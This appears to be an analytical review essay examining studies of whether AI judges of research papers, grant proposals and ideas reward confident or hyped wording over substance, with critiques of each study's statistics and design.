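Whether a rating rose or fell depended heavily on the rating the same reviewer had given the original. These are the average changes for novelty stance under standard instructions.

| Rating of the original | Assertive version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +0.654 | +0.688 |
| 4 to 5 | +0.162 | −0.243 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.337 | −0.205 |
| 8 to 10 | −0.226 | −0.757 |

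Li and colleagues warn that two effects could partly explain why rewriting seems to help bad papers and hurt good ones. The first is regression to the mean. Ratings vary by chance, so a paper that got an unusually harsh first review will tend to do better the next time, and one that got an unusually generous review will tend to do worse, even if the wording stays the same. The second is that the scale has limits, so a paper rated 9 has little room to rise.

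Their comparison with human ratings fits this explanation. They grouped the papers by human reviewers' ratings, which the luck of one AI review can't affect, and found that the effects of rewriting neither grew nor shrank steadily with quality. If rewriting really helped weak papers most, the papers that people rated lowest should have gained most.

Regression to the mean affects the assertive and cautious versions equally, since both start from the same original rating. The gap between them is therefore more trustworthy than either version's change from that rating. The gap is about half a point for originals rated 6 or higher and 0.4 for those rated 4 or 5. It disappears for originals rated 1 to 3, but that result comes from only 20 papers. Under strict instructions, 73 papers fell into the lowest band for at least one reviewer, and in that band the assertive versions gained 1.13 points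 and the cautious ones 0.69.

The average effect of novelty stance is smaller than the chance variation between repeated scores of the same text. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each of their reviewers score ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of repeated scores was about half a point for four of the six models and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. An author who gets one AI review could therefore gain or lose more from chance than from wording. Unlike chance, though, a bias towards confident prose doesn't average out over many papers.

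### Did the content stay the same?

These results depend on the rewrites preserving the papers' substance, which Li and colleagues enforced only loosely. They told the rewriting models to preserve the methods, reported values and findings, but let them change captions, tables and the interpretation of results. Their software then checked that citations, labels, equations, code and similar elements had survived, but not whether the sentences still meant the same thing.

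A cautious rewrite could therefore have dropped a true and useful explanation of how the method differs from earlier ones, in which case a reviewer would be right to give the paper less credit for novelty. This objection applies even more to evidence framing, because how strongly the text stresses the reported comparisons can affect whether a reader notices a real improvement. The six dimensions also overlap, since a model asked for bolder novelty claims may also describe the results more favorably. The gap of 0.54 therefore reflects the effect of rewriting the whole paper more assertively, and some of it may come from changes in content.

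Macharla Vasu and colleagues kept their rewrites closer to the originals and measured how close they were. About 80% of the sentences in the confident versions and 72% of those in the hedged versions were identical to sentences in the original. An automatic measure of factual consistency, on which 1 is the maximum, gave 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the hedged ones. The lower figure rose to 0.935 when the team removed hedges and emphatic words before making the comparison, so much of the difference came from the hedges themselves. These measures can't rule out a small but important change of meaning. Still, this experiment makes it hard to attribute the whole preference for confident prose to altered content. (Such changes are easier to spot in short texts, such as the research ideas in the benchmark SciStyleBench.)

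Both experiments used papers from the same machine-learning conference in the same year, and reviewers might react differently in a field where authors normally write with more caution. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, summarize other 2026 studies that also raised AI review scores by rewording abstracts or other parts of papers, but most of that evidence comes from machine learning and related fields too. Their own data on novelty phrases in published abstracts cover a much wider range of disciplines, but they did not reword the abstracts, so they cannot separate the effect of the phrases from that of the research itself.

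## Experiments with short ideas: added hype and removed content

When ideas are only a paragraph or two long, researchers can go beyond rewording them and remove the method while keeping the bold claims, to see whether the score falls. Ji and colleagues did this with SciStyleBench, a benchmark of 600 ideas from NeurIPS and ICLR papers on subjects ranging from computer science to biology and economics. It has 15 versions of each idea, nearly all written by the language model DeepSeek-V3.

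| Type | Versions |
|---|---|
| Controls | Original text; paraphrase; plain (rhetoric removed) |
| Presentation changed | Verbose; grand narrative; overconfident; novelty emphasis; application framing |
| Substance changed | Hollow (support removed, persuasive tone kept); flawed (weak logic added); enriched (substance added) |
| Mixed | Hollow with grand narrative and novelty emphasis; flawed and overconfident; enriched and verbose; grand narrative with novelty emphasis and application framing |

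An invented idea can illustrate three of these. The plain version might read:

> Sample ten answers to a question from a language model and score each pair for similarity in meaning. Treat the answers as points in a graph and link the similar ones. Report high confidence if most points form one cluster and low confidence if they split into several. Test whether low confidence predicts wrong answers on two sets of exam questions.

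With a grand narrative, novelty claims and applications added, it becomes:

> AI that knows the limits of its own knowledge would transform society. For the first time, we read a language model's confidence from the shape of its answers. Our groundbreaking method samples ten answers to a question, scores how similar in meaning each pair is, and links the similar pairs in a graph. One cluster signals high confidence, and several signal low confidence. We will test whether low confidence predicts wrong answers on two sets of exam questions, opening the way to safer tools for doctors and lawyers.

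And a hollow version with hype might read:

> AI that knows the limits of its own knowledge would transform society. For the first time, we read a language model's confidence from the shape of its answers. Our groundbreaking framework reveals the deep structure that connects these answers and turns it into a principled measure of trust, opening a new era of self-aware machines.

The hyped version has every step of the plain one, so the two should get the same novelty score. The hollow version does not explain how to compare the answers, what would count as high confidence, or how to test the result. If a judge scores the hollow version above the plain one, the wording has probably misled the judge.

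### Three measures

The judges scored the versions on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. Ji and colleagues summarize the scores with three measures. The Style Bias Index (SBI) is meant to capture how much scores change when only the presentation does. If J is the judge's score,

SBI = average of | (J(variant) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain)) |,

averaged over ideas, criteria and the versions that change only presentation. Subtracting the paraphrase's change is supposed to remove the effect of rewording as such. But J(plain) cancels, which leaves

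SBI = average of | J(variant) − J(paraphrase) |.

The plain version therefore doesn't affect the index. If a judge gives the plain and hyped versions of an idea a 3 and the paraphrase a 2, that idea adds a difference of 1 to the average, even though the hype didn't raise the score.

The absolute value also hides the direction of the change. A judge that adds half a point for hype has the same index, 0.5, as one that deducts half a point. Chance variation raises the index too, because positive and negative differences can't cancel out. If an unbiased judge's scores for the same text were normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, its index would be about 0.56. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found about that much variation in four of their six reviewers, though those reviewers were scoring full papers.

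The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) uses pairs of versions in which one is designed to have stronger substance. A judge should prefer the enriched version to the plain one, and the plain version to both the hollow and the flawed ones.

SRR = (pairs where J(stronger) > J(weaker)) / (all pairs)

The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is calculated the same way, but each pair has a strong idea in plain language and a weak one in persuasive language.

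AWR = (pairs where J(plain and strong) > J(packaged and weak)) / (all pairs)

Both rates count ties as failures, so a judge that guesses should score below 50% if it ties any pairs. A judge that tied 40% of pairs and guessed the rest would get 30%, and a judge that gave every text the same score would get zero.

That strictness helps expose judges whose style bias is low only because they barely distinguish between ideas. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training in peer review, had a bias index of just 0.078 when given literature from the idea's general field, but its SRR and AWR were both zero. Ji and colleagues do not report ties separately, though, so a low rate could mean that a judge prefers weak ideas or that it gives most ideas the same score.

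### Results without a correction for style

Ji and colleagues tested four general-purpose models as direct judges, without SciStyleExtractor, the team's add-on for flagging style. Each model judged each idea without literature, with a fixed set of papers from the field, and with the titles and abstracts of 50 papers found by searching for that idea. The bias index averaged 0.566. The judges scored the stronger version higher in 50.4% of pairs, and scored plain strong ideas above packaged weak ones in 55.4%.

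These averages conceal very large differences between judges. The table shows each judge's average over the three settings.

| Judge | Style Bias Index | Stronger version scored higher | Plain strong idea beat packaged weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 80% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 14% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 46% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 62% | 63% |

Without Llama-3.1-8B, the average bias index falls to 0.43 and the two rates rise to 62% and 70%. When given no literature, Llama scored the stronger version higher in only 2% of pairs. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, recognized the stronger version far more often than the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model may have given more tied scores, which would also fit its low bias index.

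In nine of the twelve combinations of judge and setting, judges did better on the pairs with persuasive packaging (measured by the AWR) than on the other pairs (measured by the SRR). If the packaging had made weak ideas much more convincing, they should have done worse. The comparison is imperfect, because the SRR includes pairs of enriched and plain versions, which may be harder to tell apart, and because even the ordinary hollow version keeps a persuasive tone. But it gives little reason to think that hype was the main cause of the judges' mistakes.

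Giving judges literature specific to the idea lowered the average bias index from 0.73 to 0.32, but also lowered the SRR from 54% to 44%. DeepSeek-V3.2's index fell from 0.49 to 0.20 while its SRR fell from 76% to 40%, perhaps because it gave the different versions more similar scores. Similar scores could be partly correct for novelty. The ideas come from existing papers, and Ji and colleagues do not mention removing those papers from the search results, so a judge may have had good reason to rate every version as old. The search always used the original idea, so new wording could not prevent it from finding earlier work.

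The SRR and AWR figures are also less precise than their printed standard errors indicate. For Qwen3.5-4B's SRR of 86% without literature, the printed standard error is 0.0012. That is 0.86 × 0.14 / 100, the variance for 100 comparisons, and the standard error is its square root, about 0.035. The printed errors for the other rates follow the same pattern, which suggests that each rate comes from about 100 comparisons and has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

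Ji and colleagues also ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each ranking with the top of the plain one. On average, 4.6% of the top 5 changed, and 15.9% of the top 30, or about five ideas. A system that tests only its top 30 ideas would therefore test some different ideas because of style. Some of these changes would probably happen anyway if the judge scored the plain versions twice, but there is no such repeat scoring to show how many.

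The ranking test could also understate the problem. Every idea in a ranking had the same style, so an equal boost from hype would not change the order. In a real pool, only some authors add hype, so the same boost would move their ideas up the ranking.

### The missing figure for novelty

SciStyleBench has a novelty score and a version that emphasizes novelty, but Ji and colleagues give no figure for how much the first changed in response to the second. They report the bias index for only the two criteria that changed most, 1.185 for clarity and 0.702 for feasibility. The index for novelty must be below 0.702. If these figures come from the same runs as the overall index of 0.566, and all five criteria count equally, then the average for novelty, significance and rigor is

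(5 × 0.566 − 1.185 − 0.702) / 3 ≈ 0.31.

On these assumptions, clarity makes up 42% of the overall index, and clarity scores ought to change with wording. The overall index is therefore weak evidence that wording distorts judgments of novelty, and it can't show whether novelty claims raised or lowered the novelty score.

The SRR and AWR don't isolate novelty either. A flawed method can be just as new as a sound one, so an ideal novelty judge would often give the two versions the same novelty score, which would count as a failure under these rates. The hollow version leaves out most of what a judge would need to assess its novelty. The rates do test whether judges detect missing or broken substance, which matters to anyone who picks ideas by an overall score.

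### Did the versions keep their substance?

Two annotators checked whether a sample of rewrites meant to change only presentation had preserved the substance of the original ideas. The paper's text gives a preservation rate of 93.1% for 320 pairs of original and rewritten ideas. Its table gives 92.5% for 240 pairs, 40 for each of six versions, and has no rows for novelty emphasis or application framing. Two more rows of 40 would bring the total to 320, so the table probably just omits them. If so, about 95% of the 80 missing pairs preserved the substance, but there is no separate published result for novelty emphasis, the version most relevant to novelty. The table also contains percentages, such as 98.3%, that are impossible with 40 pairs.

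The annotators were least satisfied with the version that combined a grand narrative, novelty claims and applications. They said 87.5% of these rewrites preserved the substance and 82.5% matched the original in quality. So a judge would sometimes be right to score this version differently from the original.

Another check compared three models' ratings with those of human evaluators. DeepSeek-V3.2's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the human ratings, which seems high given that it recognized stronger substance in only 62% of pairs. A judge might rank different ideas much as people do but still miss differences between versions of the same idea.

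All these results come from ideas that a model rewrote on instruction. A real author might hide a weak idea's gaps more or less skillfully. The rewriting model was also an earlier model related to DeepSeek-V3.2, so the rewrites may have been more familiar to that judge than to the others. The other three general-purpose judges are small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and much stronger models are now available.

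### Shorter answers to a creativity test

In the Alternative Uses Task, people think of unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. Automated scoring often rates language models' answers as more original than people's. Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (*AI is Misled by GenAI*, 2025) tested how much of this advantage comes from style. They collected answers from seven models on a modified version of the task, then made the answers less verbose while keeping the core ideas. To invent an example, "Transform the humble brick into a rustic bed warmer for chilly winter nights" might become "Heat it and use it to warm a bed".

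Four automated tools scored the models' original answers, the reworded versions, and answers from 30 people. The original answers had a median advantage over the human answers of d = 1.46, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Rewording cut this advantage by almost half, to 0.80. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average model answer scored higher than 93% of human answers before rewording and 79% after.

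This is direct evidence that wording can raise an automated originality score, but the scoring tools were not language models following a prompt. Two were models trained to score creativity, and two measured semantic distance, which is how far an answer's meaning is from a reference point such as the object's name. Extra words can increase that distance without improving the idea. The rewording could also have removed details that made some uses original. A stricter test would also expand the human answers in the style of the models' answers and check whether the human scores rise.

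Not all automated scoring rewards extra text. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes an experiment that added meaningless text to written test answers before a language-model system scored them. Adding text that named the skill being tested or rephrased the question's scenario changed scores by at most 0.01 standard deviations. Repeating the whole answer lowered the score, and additions raised it only if they contained new, meaningful information. This is good evidence against a general preference for length. But the system scored competence rather than originality, and repetition is probably easier to recognize as empty than a confident claim to be first.

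### Empty statements rated as profound

Some of the earliest evidence that language models overrate empty text comes from a repeat of Pennycook and colleagues' experiment on pseudo-profound statements. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and several smaller models to rate the profoundness of 30 of the original nonsense statements, ten mundane sentences and ten motivational quotations, using the same scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 gave the nonsense an average of 3.70, compared with 2.56 from people. The main text gives detailed statistics only for GPT-4.

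GPT-4 overrated all three kinds of statement by about the same amount, so its high ratings show a tendency to overrate statements in general rather than nonsense in particular. Flan-T5, Vicuna and Llama-2 are better evidence of a weakness for nonsense, because they overrated it more than the other statements, or overrated only the nonsense. Unlike the others, Tk-Instruct gave lower ratings than people did, even to the motivational quotations.

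The version of Llama-2 trained on human feedback gave higher ratings than the version without that training. Herrera-Berg and colleagues suggest that such training may make models more credulous, though a comparison of only two models can't establish this.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made no significant difference. Including one or three example ratings in the prompt lowered its scores for nonsense to about the human level without significantly changing its scores for the other statements. GPT-4 could evidently tell the nonsense from the rest once it had examples of how to use the scale.

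All these models are now several generations old, and later studies have mostly tested related abilities instead of repeating the ratings. The closest is a student research report by Thomas (2026). *Mapping 'Profundity' in LLMs* examined how Llama-3 8B internally represents 600 profound, pseudo-profound and mundane statements. A simple classifier sorted the representations into these three groups with 98% accuracy. But the main difference between statements was how abstract or concrete their words were, and the profound and pseudo-profound groups partly overlapped when Thomas reduced the representations to three dimensions.

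The classifier could have reached its high accuracy by learning the style of each source, so the result doesn't show that the model can recognize a lack of meaning. A template-based program produced the pseudo-profound statements, Claude helped write the mundane ones, and the profound ones were quotations from well-known authors.

Small models can also be stricter than people about odd sentences. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) had Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B rate how much sense 200 sentences made, including "The thunderstorm runs the portrait", and both models gave lower ratings than the human raters did. But the people also saw contexts in which the sentences might make sense, which may have raised their ratings. The sentences also contain obvious clashes between words, which a hollow research proposal may not.

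BullshitBench tests whether a model objects to a nonsensical question or goes along with it. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from all developers accepted such questions at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025, and newer Claude models then began to object more than 70% of the time. In results that the benchmark's developer, petergpt, posted in *BullshitBench v2* in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model clearly objected to 34 of 100 questions and partly challenged another 39.

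A model that objects to a nonsensical question might still give an empty proposal a high score if the prompt asks only for a number. But recent models differ so much that the 2023 ratings are a poor guide to how a current judge would score empty text.

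## Judges' scores compared with publication, funding and later research

In most of the experiments so far, language models rewrote the texts on instruction. Records of published papers and grant proposals cover almost every discipline, and the authors chose the wording themselves, but nobody held the substance constant.

### Novelty phrases in published abstracts

Kousha and Thelwall used 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment in which experts grade research from one to four stars. Three ChatGPT models graded the articles on the same scale from their titles and abstracts. One model, ChatGPT-5 mini, also scored originality, significance and rigour separately.

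To find novelty claims, Kousha and Thelwall extracted 30,303 common three-word phrases from the abstracts. Another language model picked out 810 that looked like claims of newness, and the researchers kept the 282 that both considered clear, such as "the first attempt". They had already removed headings such as "Originality/value", so that headings required by journals would not count as authors' claims. About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of the phrases.

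Abstracts with a phrase scored higher on originality by 0.133 points in the social sciences, 0.116 in health and life sciences, 0.103 in engineering and physical sciences, and 0.074 in the arts and humanities. For rigour, the gap was 0.037 in the arts and humanities and close to zero in the two science groups. Originality had the largest gap of the three criteria in 30 of 34 fields. The four exceptions were all in the arts and humanities, and each had fewer than 60 abstracts with a phrase.

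In the rewriting experiment by Li and colleagues, assertive novelty wording raised soundness scores almost as much as contribution scores. Here rigour scores hardly differed in the sciences, so a general preference for confident prose is a poor explanation for the originality gap. The data fit two other explanations equally well. ChatGPT may treat the phrase "the first" as evidence of originality, or authors who use the phrase may often have done something first, which would raise originality scores but not rigour scores.

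The differences between phrases suggest that the surrounding content affects the score. Abstracts with "report the first" scored 0.348 points higher on originality than abstracts with other novelty phrases. With "for the first", the difference was only 0.094. Both phrases are claims of priority, so a judge that rewarded only such claims should score them about equally. Perhaps "report the first" usually introduces a specific discovery, while authors can add "for the first time" to almost anything.

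Some of the novelty phrases may describe other people's work, since nobody checked each occurrence in context. Longer abstracts have more room for such a phrase, and in many fields ChatGPT gives them higher scores anyway.

A judge that sees only an abstract must rely mostly on the authors' account of their work. In *NovBench* (2026), GPT-4o and a specialized model assessed papers' novelty, and their positive comments came almost entirely from the methods and contributions that the papers explicitly stated. A judge that works this way is as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one.

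### The comparison with departmental averages

Kousha and Thelwall also wanted to know whether ChatGPT favored these papers more than human experts had. But the REF deleted its grades for individual articles as part of its privacy policy, so they gave every article the average grade of the articles from its department. They converted these averages and the ChatGPT scores into percentile ranks within each field, and calculated

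rank gain = ChatGPT percentile − departmental percentile.

Articles with a novelty phrase had a higher average rank gain in 33 of 34 fields, and the difference was statistically significant in 26.

This does not show that experts disagreed with ChatGPT about any paper. Suppose a department submitted ten articles, and experts gave four stars to the two that claimed novelty and three stars to the other eight. The comparison would give all ten the departmental average of 3.2. Even a model that reproduced the experts' grades exactly would put the two articles above that average and the other eight below it, so the articles with novelty claims would have the higher rank gain.

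### Long words and long sentences

The same researchers looked for an association with complex language in nearly the same set of articles. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, measured complexity mainly with the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

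More complex abstracts received significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of 34 fields. Their departmental averages were significantly higher in only nine fields and significantly lower in six, including Education and Philosophy. Giving every article in a department the same average grade tends to weaken correlations, and the abstract of the journal version, *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, acknowledges that this may explain the difference in some fields.

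Six health and life science fields also had grades for individual articles, 500 per field. In clinical medicine, complexity correlated at 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 with these grades. In public health the figures were 0.22 and 0.04. However, the grades were Thelwall's own estimates, not REF panel verdicts. One person's grades also contain more chance variation than an average of many ChatGPT runs, and chance variation weakens correlations. To explain the whole gap in clinical medicine, though, it would have to make up at least 86% of the variance in Thelwall's grades, which seems too much.

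ChatGPT's scores probably do rise with complexity more than a human reader's would, but it is unclear whether the complex language causes the higher scores. When Li and colleagues had models make the vocabulary and syntax of whole papers more sophisticated, the ratings hardly changed. Those rewrites kept the topic fixed, whereas in the REF data the words change with the topic. An abstract about immunohistochemistry has longer words than one about a survey of nurses. Kousha and Thelwall cite earlier work on tourism research in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to complex statistical methods and lower scores to surveys. A preference for certain methods could therefore look like a preference for long words.

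The citation data are consistent with this. In several medical and scientific fields, complexity had a weaker and usually negative correlation with citations. Kousha and Thelwall adjusted the citation counts for narrow field and year, which removes many differences between topics, but did not adjust the ChatGPT scores in this way.

The rewriting results do not rule out that style affected scores in the REF data, because they come from different models reading full machine-learning papers. Style may matter more when a judge sees only an abstract. A direct test would be to rewrite a sample of the REF abstracts in plainer language and score them again.

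### Funding decisions that ignored novelty

An Austrian study provides evidence to the contrary. According to Kousha and Thelwall's summary, Machado's *Generative AI bias against scientific novelty* (2026) had ChatGPT-4o compare pairs of proposals, from a set of 139 submitted to the Austrian Science Fund, and choose which should be funded. People were more likely to fund proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but the model was no more likely to choose them.

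A judge can reward claims of novelty and still undervalue novelty itself. Write its score as

J = aC + bN + other qualities,

where C is how strongly a text claims to be new and N is how new the idea is. Rewriting experiments change C while trying to keep N fixed, so they estimate a. Machado's result is about b. A judge with a positive a and a b of zero would give extra credit for "the first" and none for actually being first.

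Almost every grant applicant claims to be doing something new, so C may vary little between proposals. If so, the model has to identify what is new from the substance of the idea, which takes knowledge of the field. The model may also have recognized novelty but chosen against it, because the question was which proposal should get the money, and a new idea can look risky.

How much novelty should count also depends on the funding scheme. *Inside the Funding Process* (Kolarz and Machado, 2025) analyzed 140 reviews from another evaluation at the Austrian fund. Reviewers gave novelty significantly more priority in the first round, which the fund had designed to reward new ideas, than in the second, when scientific quality became the priority. A model that isn't given a scheme's purpose could weigh novelty and quality differently from the scheme's reviewers.

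The Austrian result is suggestive at best. With 139 proposals, a modest preference for novelty could easily go undetected, and finding no preference is a weaker result than finding a bias against novelty. The comparison may also overstate how much novelty influenced the human reviewers. Reviewers who like a proposal tend to praise everything about it, so their novelty ratings would be higher for funded proposals even if novelty played no part in the decision.

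People do not reliably reward novelty either. In 2016 Boudreau and colleagues published an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Highly novel research proposals ‘being systematically rejected’* (2016) reports that highly novel proposals received worse ratings than moderately novel ones, though proposals with little novelty also did badly. Evaluators were harsher on proposals in their own specialism, which lowered a proposal by about 30 places in a ranking of 150, and high novelty lowered it by a similar amount. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, told Times Higher Education that funders could measure novelty separately, for example with the team's keyword method, and take it into account.

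Novelty measured by keywords can differ from novelty as reviewers see it. A reviewer who doesn't understand an unusual proposal may rate it as neither good nor novel. If that happened in the Austrian study, the human ratings would be too low for some of the newest ideas, and a model whose scores differed from those ratings would not always be wrong.

Reviewers also disagree a great deal among themselves. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compares scores from six open models with those from the people who assessed 2,267 British grant applications. The best model's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. The gap was much wider for members of the final funding panels, whose scores had a correlation of 0.14 with the model's and 0.38 with each other's. But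 panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which should bring their scores closer together, and the models saw only two sections of each application. These were all overall scores, so they don't show how much of the agreement was about novelty.

Some funders already act on such scores. Times Higher Education reported in September 2026 that AI had eliminated half of the applications in a British call for cybersecurity research before any person read them (*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*). After a backlash, the funder promised to look at all the applications again (*Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

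### Ideas that later appeared in print

An idea can be judged by whether researchers later take it up, rather than by asking reviewers. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) simulated the wait by treating June 2023 as the present. Llama-3.3-70B generated 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half using papers published before that date and half using only the topic's name. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each idea three times from 1 to 10 for novelty and other qualities.

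Jiang then ran a semantic search for each idea among the titles and abstracts of 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025, and counted a paper as a match if it was similar enough. Each matching paper received an impact score,

h = 0.6c + 0.4v,

where c is its citation count on a scale from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. The idea got the highest h among its matches, or zero if it had none.

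Among the 100 ideas generated with literature, those the judge rated more novel tended to have lower impact scores (rank correlation −0.29). Among the 100 generated without literature, the correlation was −0.14 and not statistically significant. The judge gave this second group a higher average novelty score, 7.11 compared with 6.68, but only 42% of its ideas matched a later paper, compared with 81% in the first group.

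Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Some of the examples fit this conclusion. The judge gave an overall score of 8 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of many agents, but the idea matched no paper, and Jiang considers it too broad to publish. High-scoring ideas that matched no paper were typically "holistic frameworks" and "unified approaches".

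But a judge with no such weakness could have produced the same negative correlation. Qwen3-32B came out in 2025, so its training data probably covered many of the later papers that Jiang compared with the generated ideas. One idea, an add-on for controlling image generators, matched IP-Adapter, which has 1,397 citations. A judge whose training data covered IP-Adapter should rate this idea as less novel, and the more famous a later paper is, the more likely the training data is to cover it. The prompt defines novelty as originality beyond incremental extensions, but doesn't include an instruction to judge it as of 2023.

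The generator has a related problem, because Llama's training data ran until December 2023, six months after the pretended date. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin against leaks, but they mean that the training data could include papers the model was supposed to predict.

Later impact is also a poor measure of novelty in principle. Jiang compared the ideas only with later papers, so an idea that restated a popular method from 2021 could score well if people were still publishing variations of it in 2024. The typical score among the ideas generated with literature was 0.403, almost certainly 0.4 for a conference paper and next to nothing for citations. So the measure mostly reflects whether an idea resembles a paper accepted by a leading conference. Ideas in crowded areas are more likely to resemble one, and they are also less likely to be new.

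Jiang acknowledges that a truly original idea may match no later research because nobody pursued it within 30 months. Thelwall and colleagues make a similar objection to judging grant proposals by their results, since a reasonable vaccine idea can fail because of unforeseeable side effects.

A fairer test would count an idea as novel for its time only if no earlier paper contained it, and would use a judge whose training ended before the later papers came out. Kousha and Thelwall report that Huang and colleagues (2025) at least supplied earlier work, giving six models 965 biomedical papers, each with five earlier related papers for comparison. One set contained papers that had led to Nobel Prizes, other papers by the same laureates, and random papers. The models could partly tell the levels of originality apart but were "overly lenient". This result may still overstate their ability, because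 the models are likely to have learned which discoveries won a Nobel Prize.

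## Where judges and human experts disagree about novelty

A novelty judge can be tested indirectly against later publications, or more directly by comparing its verdicts with those of experts who read the same ideas. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria ran the direct test on research questions, which are easier to compare than full proposals because they don't commit to a method. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* describes their benchmark, RQ-Bench, which has 1,434 questions from 746 well-cited computer science papers, all from 2025 or early 2026.

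For each paper, language models identified the most influential earlier work and the gaps in it that the paper addressed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reconstructed the question the paper had set out to answer. People checked 50 of these questions and agreed that each paper addressed its question. Six models then read the same earlier work and each wrote five questions of their own.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness, and how well they addressed a gap. In 50 cases, two experts also compared the paper's question with the highest-scoring of GPT-5.5's five questions. The experts chose the question they found less obvious, without knowing which one was GPT-5.5's.

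| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

One pair of questions started from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The question from a later paper was how to use tree search, AlphaZero's method of looking ahead, in training language models to reason. GPT-5.5's question was what changes AlphaZero would need to play shogi well under the "entering-king rule". Both experts found the later paper's question less obvious, but both judges chose GPT-5.5's.

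The experts said that many of the generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues suggest that judges may favor this "gap language". That is plausible, but nobody tested it by rewording the questions. A general preference for AI-written prose is a less likely explanation, because Gemini had written out the papers' questions too. When Gemini was the judge, it preferred GPT-5.5's questions to ones it had worded itself.

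### Five chances against one

The judges' apparent preference for GPT-5.5 is partly a result of each contest including five questions from GPT-5.5 and only one from the paper. If a judge considered all six equally good on average and gave no ties, one of GPT-5.5's questions would get the top score in 5/6, or 83%, of contests. With Gemini as judge, this happened in 82% of contests. The figure was lower for DeepSeek, but it also gave many more ties.

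So a judge with no preference for GPT-5.5's questions, or even one that scored at random, could have produced figures like these. The scores weren't simply random, though, because across the whole benchmark Gemini rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the paper's in 79% of cases, compared with only 40% for the much smaller Qwen3-30B, which also had five chances.

Choosing the best-scoring of GPT-5.5's five questions does not explain why the experts disagreed with the judges. If the judges' scores reflected what experts find non-obvious, that choice should have helped GPT-5.5 with the experts too. But Expert 1 preferred the paper's question in 39 pairs and GPT-5.5's in 7. Expert 2's preference, 28 pairs to 19, could be due to chance.

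Each expert agreed with each judge on only 22% to 40% of pairs, but two evaluators who usually favor opposite sides would rarely agree even if they ignored the individual questions. The last column below shows how often the two evaluators in each row would agree if they chose independently but kept their overall preferences. For Expert 1 and Gemini, this is 0.14 × 0.82 + 0.78 × 0.08 + 0.08 × 0.10 ≈ 19%.

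| Evaluators | Agreed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 60% | 49% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% |

None of these gaps is large for a sample of 50. The judges barely agreed with the experts or with each other about which questions were less obvious. The experts agreed with each other somewhat more. If the judges all favored certain wording, they should have agreed more than this, so noisy scoring is at least as good an explanation.

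### Narrow questions

Sinhahajari and colleagues tried to measure the narrowness that the experts had complained about. They first used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to compare each question with the contributions of its background papers. A narrow question should be very similar to those contributions. But the papers' own questions were more similar to them than GPT-5.5's were, averaging 0.54 in one embedding model, compared with 0.46. A novelty score based on distance from earlier work would therefore have favored GPT-5.5, as the judges did.

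The same two judges then scored each question's narrowness, meaning how much it depended on the background paper's particular method, data or results. They now favored the paper's question in 82% and 90% of the 50 pairs. These choices matched Expert 1's choices about non-obviousness in 72% to 76% of pairs, which Sinhahajari and colleagues consider strong agreement. But always choosing the paper's question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of pairs. The judges' choices matched Expert 2's in 46% to 50% of pairs, and always choosing the paper's question would have matched in 56%. So there is no good evidence that narrowness scores predict which individual questions experts will find obvious.

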